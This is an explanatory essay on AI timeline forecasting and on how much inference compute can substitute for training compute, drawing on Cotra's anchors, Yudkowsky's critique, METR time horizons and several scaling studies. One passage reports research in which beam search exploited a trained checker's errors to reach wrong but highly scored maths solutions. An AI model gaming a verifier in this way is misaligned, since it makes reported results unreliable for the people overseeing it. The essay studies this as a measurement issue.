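In a separate article on returns to scale, Epoch AI uses the exchange between training and inference compute to estimate how much work a stock of chips can produce. Output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that one order of magnitude of training compute replaces. Output is proportional to I because twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work. If c is 1, doubling both training and inference compute from 1e26 to 2e26 FLOP quadruples output. Epoch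 AI applies the formula only over a limited range, because otherwise generating a token would eventually take less than one FLOP. The formula works best for work that can be divided among copies, such as routine programming. It's less convincing for a problem that no copy can solve, because running a thousand more copies may achieve nothing.

### Inference for users and inference inside training

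So far inference has meant answering users, but developers also run models as part of training. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguished these two uses while discussing laws that apply to models based on their training compute. His essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), was later revised as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Inference-at-deployment is compute spent on users' requests. Inference-during-training means running a model at length to get better results than usual, then training a model on those results.

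Ord's essay offers a rule of thumb for deployment, in which effective orders of magnitude (OOM) equal the OOM of pretraining plus 0.7 times the OOM of inference. A hundredfold increase in inference would then be worth 1.4 OOM of pretraining. He warns against relying on this too much, because the benefit varies by task and users can choose where to apply the extra inference. Someone might use 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep maths problem and nothing extra on everything else, whereas a larger pretraining run raises the cost of every use.

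If a system uses a hundred times as much inference compute per task, the same chips can also run only a hundredth as many copies. Two systems could therefore reach the same score while one supplies 1% as much labour as the other. Forecasters of transformative AI have to account for this difference, though forecasters of capability alone might not.

Ord's appendix shows when these costs become important. Leaving out constant factors, the total compute over a system's life is

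total = N × D + post-training + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers and I, here, the number of tokens per answer. He suggests 1e12 parameters, 1e13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer as typical for a model of GPT-4's class. Deployment then overtakes pretraining after 1e10 answers. With 30,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, it would do so after about 330 million.

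Ord's main example of inference during training is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. Its network suggested moves, and a search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves than the network's first guesses. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search and repeated the process over 29 million games. The finished system had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s.

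Training had thus built much of the search's benefit into the network, where later games could use it without extra compute. Cotra's total would count the compute used for that search as training compute. But without search, the network was still more than 2,000 points weaker, so even this system's superhuman play depended on inference at the time of use.

Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language models and could greatly speed up progress. By October 2025 he had added that developers' failure to show it working so far "should give pause". But developers do use inference on a large scale in training. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4. If so, a forecaster who counted only pretraining would have missed about half of Grok 4's training compute.

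### Counting all of a developer's research compute

Ord also mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for its successor, o3. That compute isn't part of either model's training run in the narrow sense, and it didn't serve any user. Compute used for failed runs, small experiments and AI agents that write research code is similarly hard to classify. One solution is to count all the compute a developer uses for research.

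According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model has separate production functions for hardware research, software research, and ordinary goods and services, and each takes effective compute as an input alongside labour and capital. The model therefore counts the compute that runs AI researchers as well as the compute that trains them, but it leaves out data and training environments, which a full account of reinforcement learning would need.

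Relabelling distorts a total for all research less easily, but that total measures something different from Cotra's requirement. It includes failed experiments, so two developers could arrive at identical systems with very different totals. If a developer's experiments lead to an algorithm that halves the compute needed for training, a forecaster who adds those experiments to effective compute and also applies the efficiency gain would be double counting.

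### More parameters and a brain that fixes few of them

Counting inference and reinforcement learning compute gives the forecaster more numbers to choose, including the exchange rate between training and inference compute, the range over which that rate holds, the number of uses and the highest price per hour that anyone will pay. Someone who wants a particular date therefore has more ways to reach it, which makes the framework even harder to refute. For example, raising the cap on how much training compute can be exchanged for inference compute from 1 order of magnitude to 3 lowers the training requirement by as much as a hundredfold.

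Specialists can find such models hard to use, too. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, reviewing GATE for Epoch AI, found its parameters less intuitive to set than those of Davidson's model. He also found the results confusing, perhaps because the parameter values differed so much from those he thought likely.

Proponents can reply that leaving the exchange out sets its value to zero, which o1 already showed is wrong for some tasks. They can also measure the exchange rate on existing models, as they do with growth rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared models on a set of hard science questions and found a rate in line with Villalobos and Atkinson's. This answers the complaint about arbitrary choices fairly well for current systems. It is weaker evidence about Cotra's medium-horizon model, which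 would take over eight orders of magnitude more training compute than the models compared.

The extra terms also allow predictions that a training figure alone does not. Epoch AI's argument implies that training and inference budgets should stay within a factor of ten of each other. If a developer spent fifty times as much on inference as on training, either the exchange rate between the two would have to be extreme or the techniques for trading one for the other would have to be exhausted. The second explanation makes the test fairly weak unless someone specifies in advance where those techniques run out.

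The brain is less useful for estimating the new quantities than the old ones. At 1e15 FLOP per second, a person who works on a problem for eight hours uses about 3e19 FLOP, and a forecaster could take that as the inference budget for a day's task. But a model's written reasoning has no obvious equivalent in seconds of human thought. Biology also doesn't show how much less a brain would need to learn if it could deliberate a thousand times longer over each decision. Forecasters have to estimate that trade-off from experiments on machines. Cotra took her data requirements from machines too, so proponents can reasonably do the same.

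Davidson's reviewer considered chains of thought a qualitative advance that the usual measures of algorithmic efficiency couldn't capture, and "wouldn't be shocked" if some trick of that kind brought AGI within a few years. An exchange rate between training and inference compute only makes sense if more training could have achieved the same result. Villalobos and Atkinson found that it apparently couldn't in programs that play the board game Hex. As the programs approached perfect play, making the network larger was no longer enough, and they improved further only with more search during the game.

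## The view that the framework's assumptions are obsolete

If the abilities that matter for transformative AI behave like near-perfect play at Hex, no single amount of training compute is the right one, and a forecaster gains nothing by estimating it more carefully. Some critics conclude that forecasters should drop the compute requirement. Others would keep it but stop using the brain to estimate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general case three years before o1.

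### Yudkowsky's argument from a change of method

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is a dialogue in which Yudkowsky argues with Moravec, other past forecasters and an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy. The spokesman's answers are Yudkowsky's guesses at what Cotra's colleagues would have said.

He says the arrival date of AGI depends on three unknowns: how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware it takes to build one at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly right. Supercomputers reached his target of 10 trillion operations per second in 2008, two years earlier than he predicted, but nobody knew how to turn that hardware into AGI.

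Yudkowsky thinks the missing number can't be estimated from the brain, because a machine will use computation very differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but predicting AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts would be obviously silly, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expects that Cotra's comparison would look just as silly if people knew as much about how brains and future AIs use computation. He predicts that developers will find "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way", rather than train her brain-sized network a bit more efficiently each year.

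The essay recounts that when Moravec was writing in 1988, a programmer wrote a search algorithm for chess and ran it, so nearly all the computation took place during play. Even in 2007, the winners of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 fairly small models because they had no standard way of turning much more compute into better predictions. Developers came to see an enormous separate training phase as necessary only after deep learning took over. Moravec left out training compute because the AI of his day hardly used any. Similarly, Cotra's formula leaves out the gains from extra inference-time compute because the language models of 2020 benefited little from it.

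Yudkowsky didn't predict reasoning models. His example of a possible next step was mixture-of-experts, a way to train a network in smaller pieces, and he said he didn't expect it to succeed. He claimed only that some change of this kind would come if the world waited until 2050, and that nobody could predict which one or when.

### Whether a better method is just a discount on compute

The imaginary spokesman replies that Cotra's model already accounts for better methods, since the compute needed for a fixed task falls steadily in it. Yudkowsky tests this by applying her rate to the past. If the compute needed halves every two or three years, programmers limited to 2006 methods should have been able to match DeepMind's original AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its compute. Developers limited to 2017 methods that predate the transformer, the architecture all GPT models use, should have been able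 to match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute. He thinks neither is remotely true.

Scott Alexander collected several replies to this in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The most informative is from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, and draws on the history of chess programs. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending over 1,000 times less on compute. By this measure, hardware contributed much more than software. But Christiano adds that software contributed more to reaching the standard of 2015, because the old algorithms basically can't reach it on any amount of hardware.

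Cotra's forecast concerns the second kind of question. Her starting figure is the compute that 2020 algorithms would need to reach an ability no system of 2020 had. The corresponding figure in chess, the compute that 1995 algorithms would need to match 2015 play, would have been useless. Cotra answers that enough compute can always replace understanding, since in the worst case developers could rerun something like evolution. That argument keeps the requirement finite, but it leads to her evolution anchor of 1e41 FLOP, about three million times her medium-horizon estimate.

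Mark Xu, who also replied, offers a better defence. He suggests that extra compute helps each algorithm over a certain range, after which returns diminish steeply. New algorithms matter mostly because they extend that range. With little compute, the old and new methods might differ by only about one order of magnitude of compute. With a lot of compute, only the new method can use the extra, and Xu would credit most of the resulting gain to hardware.

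Reasoning models fit this account quite well. Earlier language models soon stopped benefiting from writing more, and reinforcement learning extended the range over which longer output helped. On Xu's account, compute then produced most of the improvement, as Cotra would expect. But a forecaster who relies on this has to assume that researchers will keep extending that range roughly as fast as compute grows. Vanessa Kosoy, who had raised much the same objection as Yudkowsky, found it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance should hold across very different algorithms.

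### Whether 2024 brought the change he predicted

The LessWrong reply to Alexander cites GPT-5 as evidence that the change has now happened. GPT-5's training compute was at most ten times GPT-4's, instead of the usual hundred times. Developers used to spend additional compute on a larger model, which cost more to run only because it was larger. They can now also let the model write more tokens for each answer. According to the reply, this changed the scaling relation, "the one thing" Cotra was relying on.

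The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak, because the reply supports it with a chatbot's estimate. Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 at least suggests a difference in the same direction. Counting in generations is also a problem, because OpenAI chooses the version numbers and a step from 4 to 5 need not equal a step from 3 to 4.

Ordinary algorithmic progress does not fill the gap. At Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year, it would have been worth a factor of about 14 over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, more than the missing factor of ten, but GPT-4 had benefited from the same kind of progress on top of its hundredfold growth in compute. So either GPT-5 was a smaller step than GPT-4, or something beyond the usual progress contributed to it.

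In his review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander denied that any such shift had occurred. Whether he was right depends on how large a change Yudkowsky meant. At one point Yudkowsky imagines a system with a major component that isn't a neural network at all. Reasoning models are a much smaller change than that, since developers still train them by adjusting the parameters of a large network, and even the LessWrong reply concedes that the change feels smaller than the move to transformers. But elsewhere Yudkowsky writes that even a "relatively small paradigm shift" within deep learning would make Cotra's calculation useless if it more than halved costs every two years.

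Progress has easily cleared the lower bar, since a threefold gain each year halves the compute required about every seven and a half months. But clearing that bar doesn't settle the question, because a forecaster can correct for faster progress by changing one number in Cotra's spreadsheet, and explaining it doesn't require a new method. Alexander has been right about the higher bar so far. The LessWrong reply is strongest on cases between the two bars, where the method is recognisably the same but uses compute at a different stage.

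Alexander does give Yudkowsky credit for his timelines. Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would have decades to find something better. Alexander thinks deep learning did succeed quickly, so Yudkowsky's timelines were about right even though his new paradigm never arrived. Alexander had noted a weakness in this reasoning in 2022, which is that a new paradigm might need more compute than the old one. Deep learning did, which is partly why the date Moravec forecast was too early.

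Yudkowsky answers that knowledge generally reduces the computation needed to do something. He describes two extremes, the roughly 1e43 operations that one estimate gives for evolution and the far smaller number that a single brain uses. He says gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, has already moved the computation needed to build AGI ten orders of magnitude from the first towards the second, and that further discoveries should move it further. He admits that this is a clever argument for people who insist on biological anchors, and that he doesn't reason this way himself. The argument also doesn't yield a date. He advises planning for no more than two years of warning.

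### Forecasting from the length of tasks

People who want a date for transformative AI have mostly turned to METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, used them for its scenario *AI 2027* and explains the method in *Beyond The Last Horizon*. METR had found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. The simplest forecast extends this trend to a chosen task length at which AI would transform the economy. METR chose one working month, which AI would reach in 2030 on the long-run trend, or in 2027 on the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025.

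This approach has an advantage with reasoning models because METR tests finished systems. The trend therefore includes any gains from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better scaffolds, and forecasters don't have to convert those gains into training FLOP.

The group adjusted the simple forecast by asking forecasters and specialists for ranges instead of single values, and by allowing for AI speeding up its own development. It also allowed horizons to grow faster than exponentially, on the theory that an AI able to plan a year-long project has already learned most of what it needs for a much longer one. The resulting forecasts put the most likely arrival of a "superhuman coder" around 2027, with medians from October 2027 to January 2032.

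The hard part is deciding what horizon a superhuman coder would need. One specialist's 80% range ran from 16 hours to two working years. Eli Lifland, the group's own forecaster, had a range that extended to 1,200 years because he wasn't sure that METR's tasks resembled real work. Cotra's estimates of the training requirement were spread much more widely, but the problem is of the same kind, since forecasters are trying to specify the abilities of a system nobody has seen.

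How much the choice of target horizon matters depends on whether successive doublings get easier. Suppose AI starts with a horizon of one hour, and each doubling takes 90% as much progress as the one before. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a working year, then takes about 6.9 times the progress of the first doubling, reaching 100 working years takes 8.4 times, and reaching an infinite horizon takes only 10 times. If every doubling is equally hard, the first two figures are 11 and 17.6, and no finite amount of progress gives an infinite horizon.

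The AI Futures Project included a parameter of this kind in a later version of its model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), that parameter could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's note offers a model with 8 parameters instead of the group's 33. When Kokotajlo switched his own forecast to a plain exponential, the automated coder arrived five years later, in 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought the date back to 2030.

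### What the replacement keeps from Cotra

The AI Futures Project says Cotra's report has the first discussion of horizons it knows of, though the project's own definition draws more on the work of the researcher Richard Ngo. The project also uses Cotra's concept of effective horizon length to explain why AI has struggled with long tasks. Developers train models mostly on short tasks, such as predicting the next token, which take few resources to practise and are easy to mark. They can't have a model practise a long task, such as founding a company, a billion times.

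The later model also keeps the framework's concepts of effective compute and a required level of it. The AI Futures Project considers METR's results better evidence for that level than the brain is, but says brain-based forecasting has had a surprisingly good track record compared with what most people expected at the time. In most of its simulations, better software contributes more to progress towards AGI than additional training compute does.

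Kokotajlo's own short timelines came from Cotra's model. In an online discussion of her report, he recalled changing each parameter in her spreadsheet to a value he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. One participant asked why, if the same framework could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, he didn't admit that his intuition came before the parameters. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he embraced this because a model helps him state and refine his own.

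His history makes it hard to argue that the framework had to produce long timelines, but it also supports the complaint that the framework hardly constrained anyone. The LessWrong reply adds that Kokotajlo's main improvement was to throw out the biological anchors and use his own estimate of the compute AGI would need. Since estimating that compute is the difficult part, the reply expresses uncertainty about how much of Cotra's contribution is left.

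Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons still need some compute accounting, because they have to decide which trend to extend. Horizons grew faster after 2024, and Kokotajlo's favoured explanation is that companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a low base. They can't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning makes up most of their training compute, so he expected horizon growth to fall back towards its long-run average. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that the speed-up was instead the start of the faster-than-exponential growth his theory predicts. Forecasters can't distinguish these explanations using the horizon graph alone, but knowing how much compute went into reinforcement learning would help.

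Kokotajlo said he was "quite nervous" about relying so heavily on METR's trend, partly because longer tasks cost METR far more to build and test. The forecasts also change considerably for reasons other than new evidence. The group's 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than *AI 2027* had, mainly because the forecasters changed how they modelled AI's contribution to AI research.

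### The view that language models won't get there

Yann LeCun also thinks the prevailing assumptions are wrong, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion about timelines. LeCun is a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the expectation that large language models would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". If he is right, no amount of compute would get a language model to that level, even with better algorithms of the same kind.

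According to Fortune (2026), he argued at Davos in January that language models have succeeded because "language is easy". They can pass the bar exam and write code, but they don't cope with the physical world, which is why there are still no domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere. He wants to train systems, which he calls world models, on video, audio and other sensory data until they can predict the results of an action and use those predictions to plan. His company has raised over $1 billion to pursue this approach, so he has a stake in the debate, as do the companies he criticises.

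Yudkowsky suspected something similar in 2021, guessing that a GPT scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized network with the training methods of the day would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He therefore rejected the defence that her estimate is at least a soft upper bound. Nobody has tested the guess, because developers changed their training methods long before they could afford a network that large.

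LeCun's argument is harder to apply to reasoning models than to the systems of 2021. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that today's models are useful but won't lead to human-level intelligence, and the interview attributes this to their being trained to predict sequences of tokens. Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so prediction is only part of their training. LeCun could reply that reinforcement learning works only where a computer can check the answer, and that a longer chain of text still isn't a model of the physical world.

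LeCun's position is also more compatible with Cotra's framework than it first appears. Her formula doesn't require the training data to be text, and one of her examples was a model that learns video games. A world model would still have parameters and training data, and it would still take FLOP to train. A forecaster who agreed with LeCun could keep the method, disregard the progress on language models, and expect a later date.

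The two groups of critics disagree most sharply about whether AI must master the physical world before it can transform the economy. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive step to be the automation of AI research, beginning with coding. LeCun accepts that language models can write code. Kokotajlo takes some limits of current systems seriously, especially that they can't keep learning on the job and need far more examples than a person does. But he doubts that developers must overcome either limit before AI greatly speeds up research, and he expects the missing paradigm shifts to come soon after that speedup.

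## How much inference compute can replace training compute

Counting inference compute alongside training compute requires an exchange rate between the two. Researchers have estimated it from a board game, programming contests, and maths and science exams. Most estimates fall between 1 and 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra inference for each OOM of training saved. These estimates hold only over a limited range, and the width of that range matters at least as much to a forecast as the rate does.

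### Where the exchange comes from

One way to reduce inference compute is to train a smaller model on more data. Using a published scaling law, Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that developers could reduce inference compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) if they increased training compute by 1.2 OOM. The model would have a fifth of the parameters and would be trained with 16 times the compute on about 80 times the data.

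In 2023, developers could generally use more training compute to save inference compute, but not the reverse, because they already trained most models with about as little compute as their performance allowed. They have since shifted a long way toward smaller, more heavily trained models. In an August 2026 analysis for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Fernando Ruiloba Portilla found that parameter counts were shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the number that makes the best use of training compute. The developer of one of these models could now save training compute by using a larger network, which would need more compute for inference.

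Other methods run the same network more times. One is tree search, which AlphaGo Zero used to look ahead through possible positions. Another is repeated sampling, in which a checker picks a correct answer out of many attempts. If the model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100. A chain of thought instead replaces one hard step with several easier ones.

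All of these methods have limits. On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, the curve of equal performance looks roughly like an L, and the useful trades are near the bend. On the vertical part, more inference no longer makes up for less training, because searching longer doesn't improve the results any further. On the horizontal part, more training no longer reduces the inference needed, because the program must still search at least one position or produce at least one answer.

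### The Hex experiments

The cleanest measurement of how much inference compute can replace training compute comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which used the game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because the board can be made larger or smaller without changing the rules.

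Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and Jones saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. Snapshots played each other, 1,024 games per pair, to establish their ratings. Jones set the top of the rating scale using an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

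Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board with searches of 64 positions, then varied the search during play from 1 position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in compute during play (1 OOM of training compute for 1.18 OOMs of play compute). More training could keep replacing search until the search was down to a single position.

This surprised Jones, who had expected compute during play to be much less valuable than compute in training. Jones's explanation is that a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position it might meet.

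Villalobos and Atkinson extended the experiment and found that the rate at which search could replace training depended on skill. Among weak players, it took a bit more than 1.6 OOM of extra search to replace 1 OOM of training. Among strong players, 1.1 OOM of extra search replaced 1.6 OOM of training, which made search the better use of compute. At perfect play, the two could no longer be traded, and a single combination used the least of both.

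Hex is unusually well suited to search because a program can work out the exact position after any move and tell for certain who has won. A language model writing a business plan can't work out exactly what each decision would lead to, or know for certain whether the plan would succeed.

### The 2023 estimates for other techniques

Villalobos and Atkinson made similar estimates for several techniques from whatever data other researchers had published. Their figures give the widest range over which they thought each trade between training and inference compute would work.

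| Technique | Domain | Training compute, OOM | Inference compute, OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model trained longer | Language | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tree search | Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning (removing parameters and retraining) | Vision | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | Code | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Code | 3 | 6 |
| Chain of thought | Language | no estimate | no estimate |

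They drew some rough rules from this. In most language tasks, a developer could save about 1 OOM of training compute by using 1 to 2 OOM more inference compute, unless the task depended on particular facts or a very narrow skill. In tasks that involve sequential reasoning, or that split into easier parts, 2 to 3 OOM more inference compute might save 2 OOM of training compute. Where answers are easy to check, 6 OOM more inference compute might save as much as 3 OOM.

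That last figure is the least certain. Elsewhere in the same report it appears as 3 to 4 OOM for 5 to 6 OOM, and as 4 OOM for 6 OOM near perfect accuracy. It comes from extending a fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and results on an easier set of maths problems levelled off. Villalobos and Atkinson said they had low confidence in it.

The lack of an estimate for chain of thought is a bigger gap for anyone interested in reasoning models. In 2023 users could ask a model to reason step by step but had no convenient way to vary how much it reasoned, so there was no data for fitting a curve. Reasoning models with adjustable effort have since made such measurements possible.

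Later data on repeated sampling agrees with the middle of these estimates. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that on one maths benchmark, making ten times as many attempts helped as much as using five times the training compute, a rate of about 1.4. On a coding benchmark, 1,000 times the inference compute had the same effect as slightly more than 100 times the training compute, a rate of just under 1.5.

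### What a checker contributes

Whether the saving in the table is 1 OOM or 3 depends entirely on how easily answers can be checked. If a computer can test every program a model writes, one correct program among a million is enough. If somebody can test only ten, the system first has to choose ten promising candidates. Its mistakes in choosing limit accuracy, and beyond a certain point further attempts don't improve it.

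A good checker supplies information that the model doesn't have. A model may be unable to identify which of its programs works, but running the tests shows which one does. Without such a check, the model may produce the right answer but fail to select it.

Even a perfect checker can't help if every attempt is wrong. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers right on average. If it has a one-in-ten chance on every problem, ten attempts at each problem will solve about 65% of them. But if it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 10% after a million attempts. A forecaster therefore can't work out from the average score alone how much repeated sampling will help.

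Most tasks have no perfect checker, so developers have to train a model to check the answers. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on high-school competition maths, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained a checker to score each step of a solution, then compared two ways of using it. In the first, they generated complete solutions and picked the best. In the second, called beam search, they scored partial solutions and continued only the most promising.

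Beam search did better than picking the best complete solution on fairly hard problems. On easy problems, it got worse as the researchers allowed it more attempts, up to 256, because it more often found wrong solutions that the checker scored highly. Some of these ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Picking the best complete solution didn't cause the same decline. More inference compute can therefore lower accuracy if the search exploits the checker's errors.

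Snell and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained the model to revise its own answers. As it kept revising, it changed about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so they had to use a vote or the checker to choose among the versions.

### Tests with equal budgets

Snell and colleagues also asked whether a developer should use extra compute to train a larger model or to run more inference with a smaller one. They compared their model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training data. The larger model therefore needed about 14 times as much compute, both for training and for each token it generated. They let the smaller model use the entire difference in compute for extra inference.

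How much inference compute this gives the smaller model per question depends on how heavily people use it. If the larger model is M times the size of the smaller one, and R is the number of tokens generated over the model's life for each token of pretraining, the smaller model can multiply its usual inference compute by M + 3(M − 1)/R. The researchers tested three values of R, for which the formula gives the following results when M is 14.

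| R | Smaller model's inference compute, compared with its usual amount | Compared with the larger model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 18 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times |
| 22 | 16 times | 1.1 times |

The smaller model generally outperformed the larger one when use was light and the questions were of easy or medium difficulty. At an R of 0.16, it had 1.15 OOM less training compute than the larger model and at most 1.27 OOM more inference compute, so the exchange rate must have been below about 1.1 wherever the smaller model did better.

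On hard questions, or with heavy use, training the larger model was more likely to be the better use of compute. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method of using extra inference compute helped much, so there was no useful exchange rate to measure. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not interchangeable one for one. A transformative model running in very many copies would probably be closer to the last row of the table, where a smaller model has almost no extra inference compute to make up for its weaker training.

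They used a model that its developer had not designed for repeated sampling. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied what happens when developers plan for repeated sampling from the start. They fitted scaling laws to 106 small models (5 million to 901 million parameters) to predict the best combination of model size, training data and number of attempts.

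They then compared actual models with 2.56e19 FLOP for training and 2e9 FLOP of inference for each token of the answer. With that much inference compute, a model with 37 million parameters can make 27 attempts, while one with 901 million can make only one. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model trained on far more data than usual scored 49.9%. The best model with the conventional balance of size and data had 455 million parameters and scored 27.3%. Small models did best on all eight tasks, and still did best after fine-tuning on the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

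This suggests that exchange rates between training and inference compute measured on existing models understate what developers could achieve with models built to make many attempts at each question. But the tasks were simple, and some of the winning scores were below 2%. The scoring also counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect checker that takes no compute to run. When the task is to predict a missing word, a user with such a checker would already have the answer.

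Long reasoning doesn't always save training compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models trained to give short answers with models trained to imitate the long reasoning of a stronger model. On general multiple-choice questions, a short-answer model with 7 billion parameters reached similar accuracy to a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model with a fifth of the training compute. The reasoning models also used 10 to 15 times as much inference compute on these questions as short-answer models of the same size. Even with its smaller network, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model must therefore have used about four to six times as much inference compute per question as the 7-billion-parameter short-answer model.

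### The 2026 comparison of released models

Ruiloba Portilla's analysis has the advantage of covering much larger and more recent models. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and benchmark results published by the company Artificial Analysis. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by training compute and by the number of tokens they generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

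The main result concerns GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 1e25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens per benchmark run, while models trained with about 1e24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. MIRI's report describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

The arithmetic is wrong. Dividing 1.6 million by 111,300 gives a factor of about 14, or 1.16 OOM. For a difference of 1.4 OOM, a factor of 25, the smaller models would have needed 2.8 million tokens. The correct figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 1 to 2 OOM, but near the bottom.

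Counting tokens also exaggerates how much extra inference compute the smaller model needs, because a larger model uses more compute per token. If compute per token grows with the square root of training compute, as it roughly does when developers balance parameters and data in the conventional way, the larger models use about 3.2 times as much per token. The factor of 14 then falls to 4.5, or 0.66 OOM. If the larger models use only 1.4 times as much per token, it falls to about 10, or 1 OOM. Long chains of thought have the opposite effect, because a model uses more compute per token as it attends to more text.

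The training figures are also uncertain. Each group of models covers half an OOM of training compute, so two models from groups 1 OOM apart could differ by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 OOM. Averaging several models reduces this problem. However, developers of closed models mostly don't publish their training compute, so it has to be estimated, and Ruiloba Portilla says the errors in these estimates are large enough to affect the result.

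The data are also observational, and the models differ in more than compute. They come from different companies and years, and include models from before and after the first reasoning models. If a group with less training compute contains more recent models, better data and algorithms may account for part of what looks like the benefit of longer reasoning. Inference compute would then seem to replace more training compute than it does.

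A comparison within the same report avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train. The smaller uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and the larger uses 5.1 billion, so the larger needs about 1.4 times as much compute per token. Users can adjust the reasoning effort of both models.

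The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at any given number of tokens, but the benefit of reasoning for longer varied widely. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. These gains are estimated from only two effort settings per model, so the exact ratios are not very reliable.

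When the larger model gains more from longer reasoning, giving both models the same, larger reasoning budget puts the smaller one further behind. Ruiloba Portilla found this pattern mostly on the harder benchmarks. The report's conclusions say that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, but the gpt-oss results suggest that on those tasks, inference compute adds to the advantage of more training instead of replacing it.

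### From a training requirement to its equivalent

Suppose a capability takes 1e26 FLOP to train in the usual way, and a developer can use only 1e24. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 1e24 FLOP usually uses about 1e11 FLOP per token at inference. The square-root rule gives about 1e12 FLOP per token for a model trained with 1e26, so a 1,000-token answer from that model takes about 1e15 FLOP.

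The developer needs to save 2 OOM of training compute. Under Villalobos and Atkinson's rule, this takes 2 to 3 OOM more inference compute for a task with sequential reasoning, bringing the total to 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP per answer. The smaller model uses a tenth as much compute per token, so it can generate 1 million to 10 million tokens with that amount. It could use them for 100 to 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, if there is a way to pick out the right one.

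| | Conventional model | Cheaper training, dearer inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1e26 FLOP | 1e24 FLOP |
| Compute per token | 1e12 FLOP | 1e11 FLOP |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million |
| Compute per answer | 1e15 FLOP | 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP |

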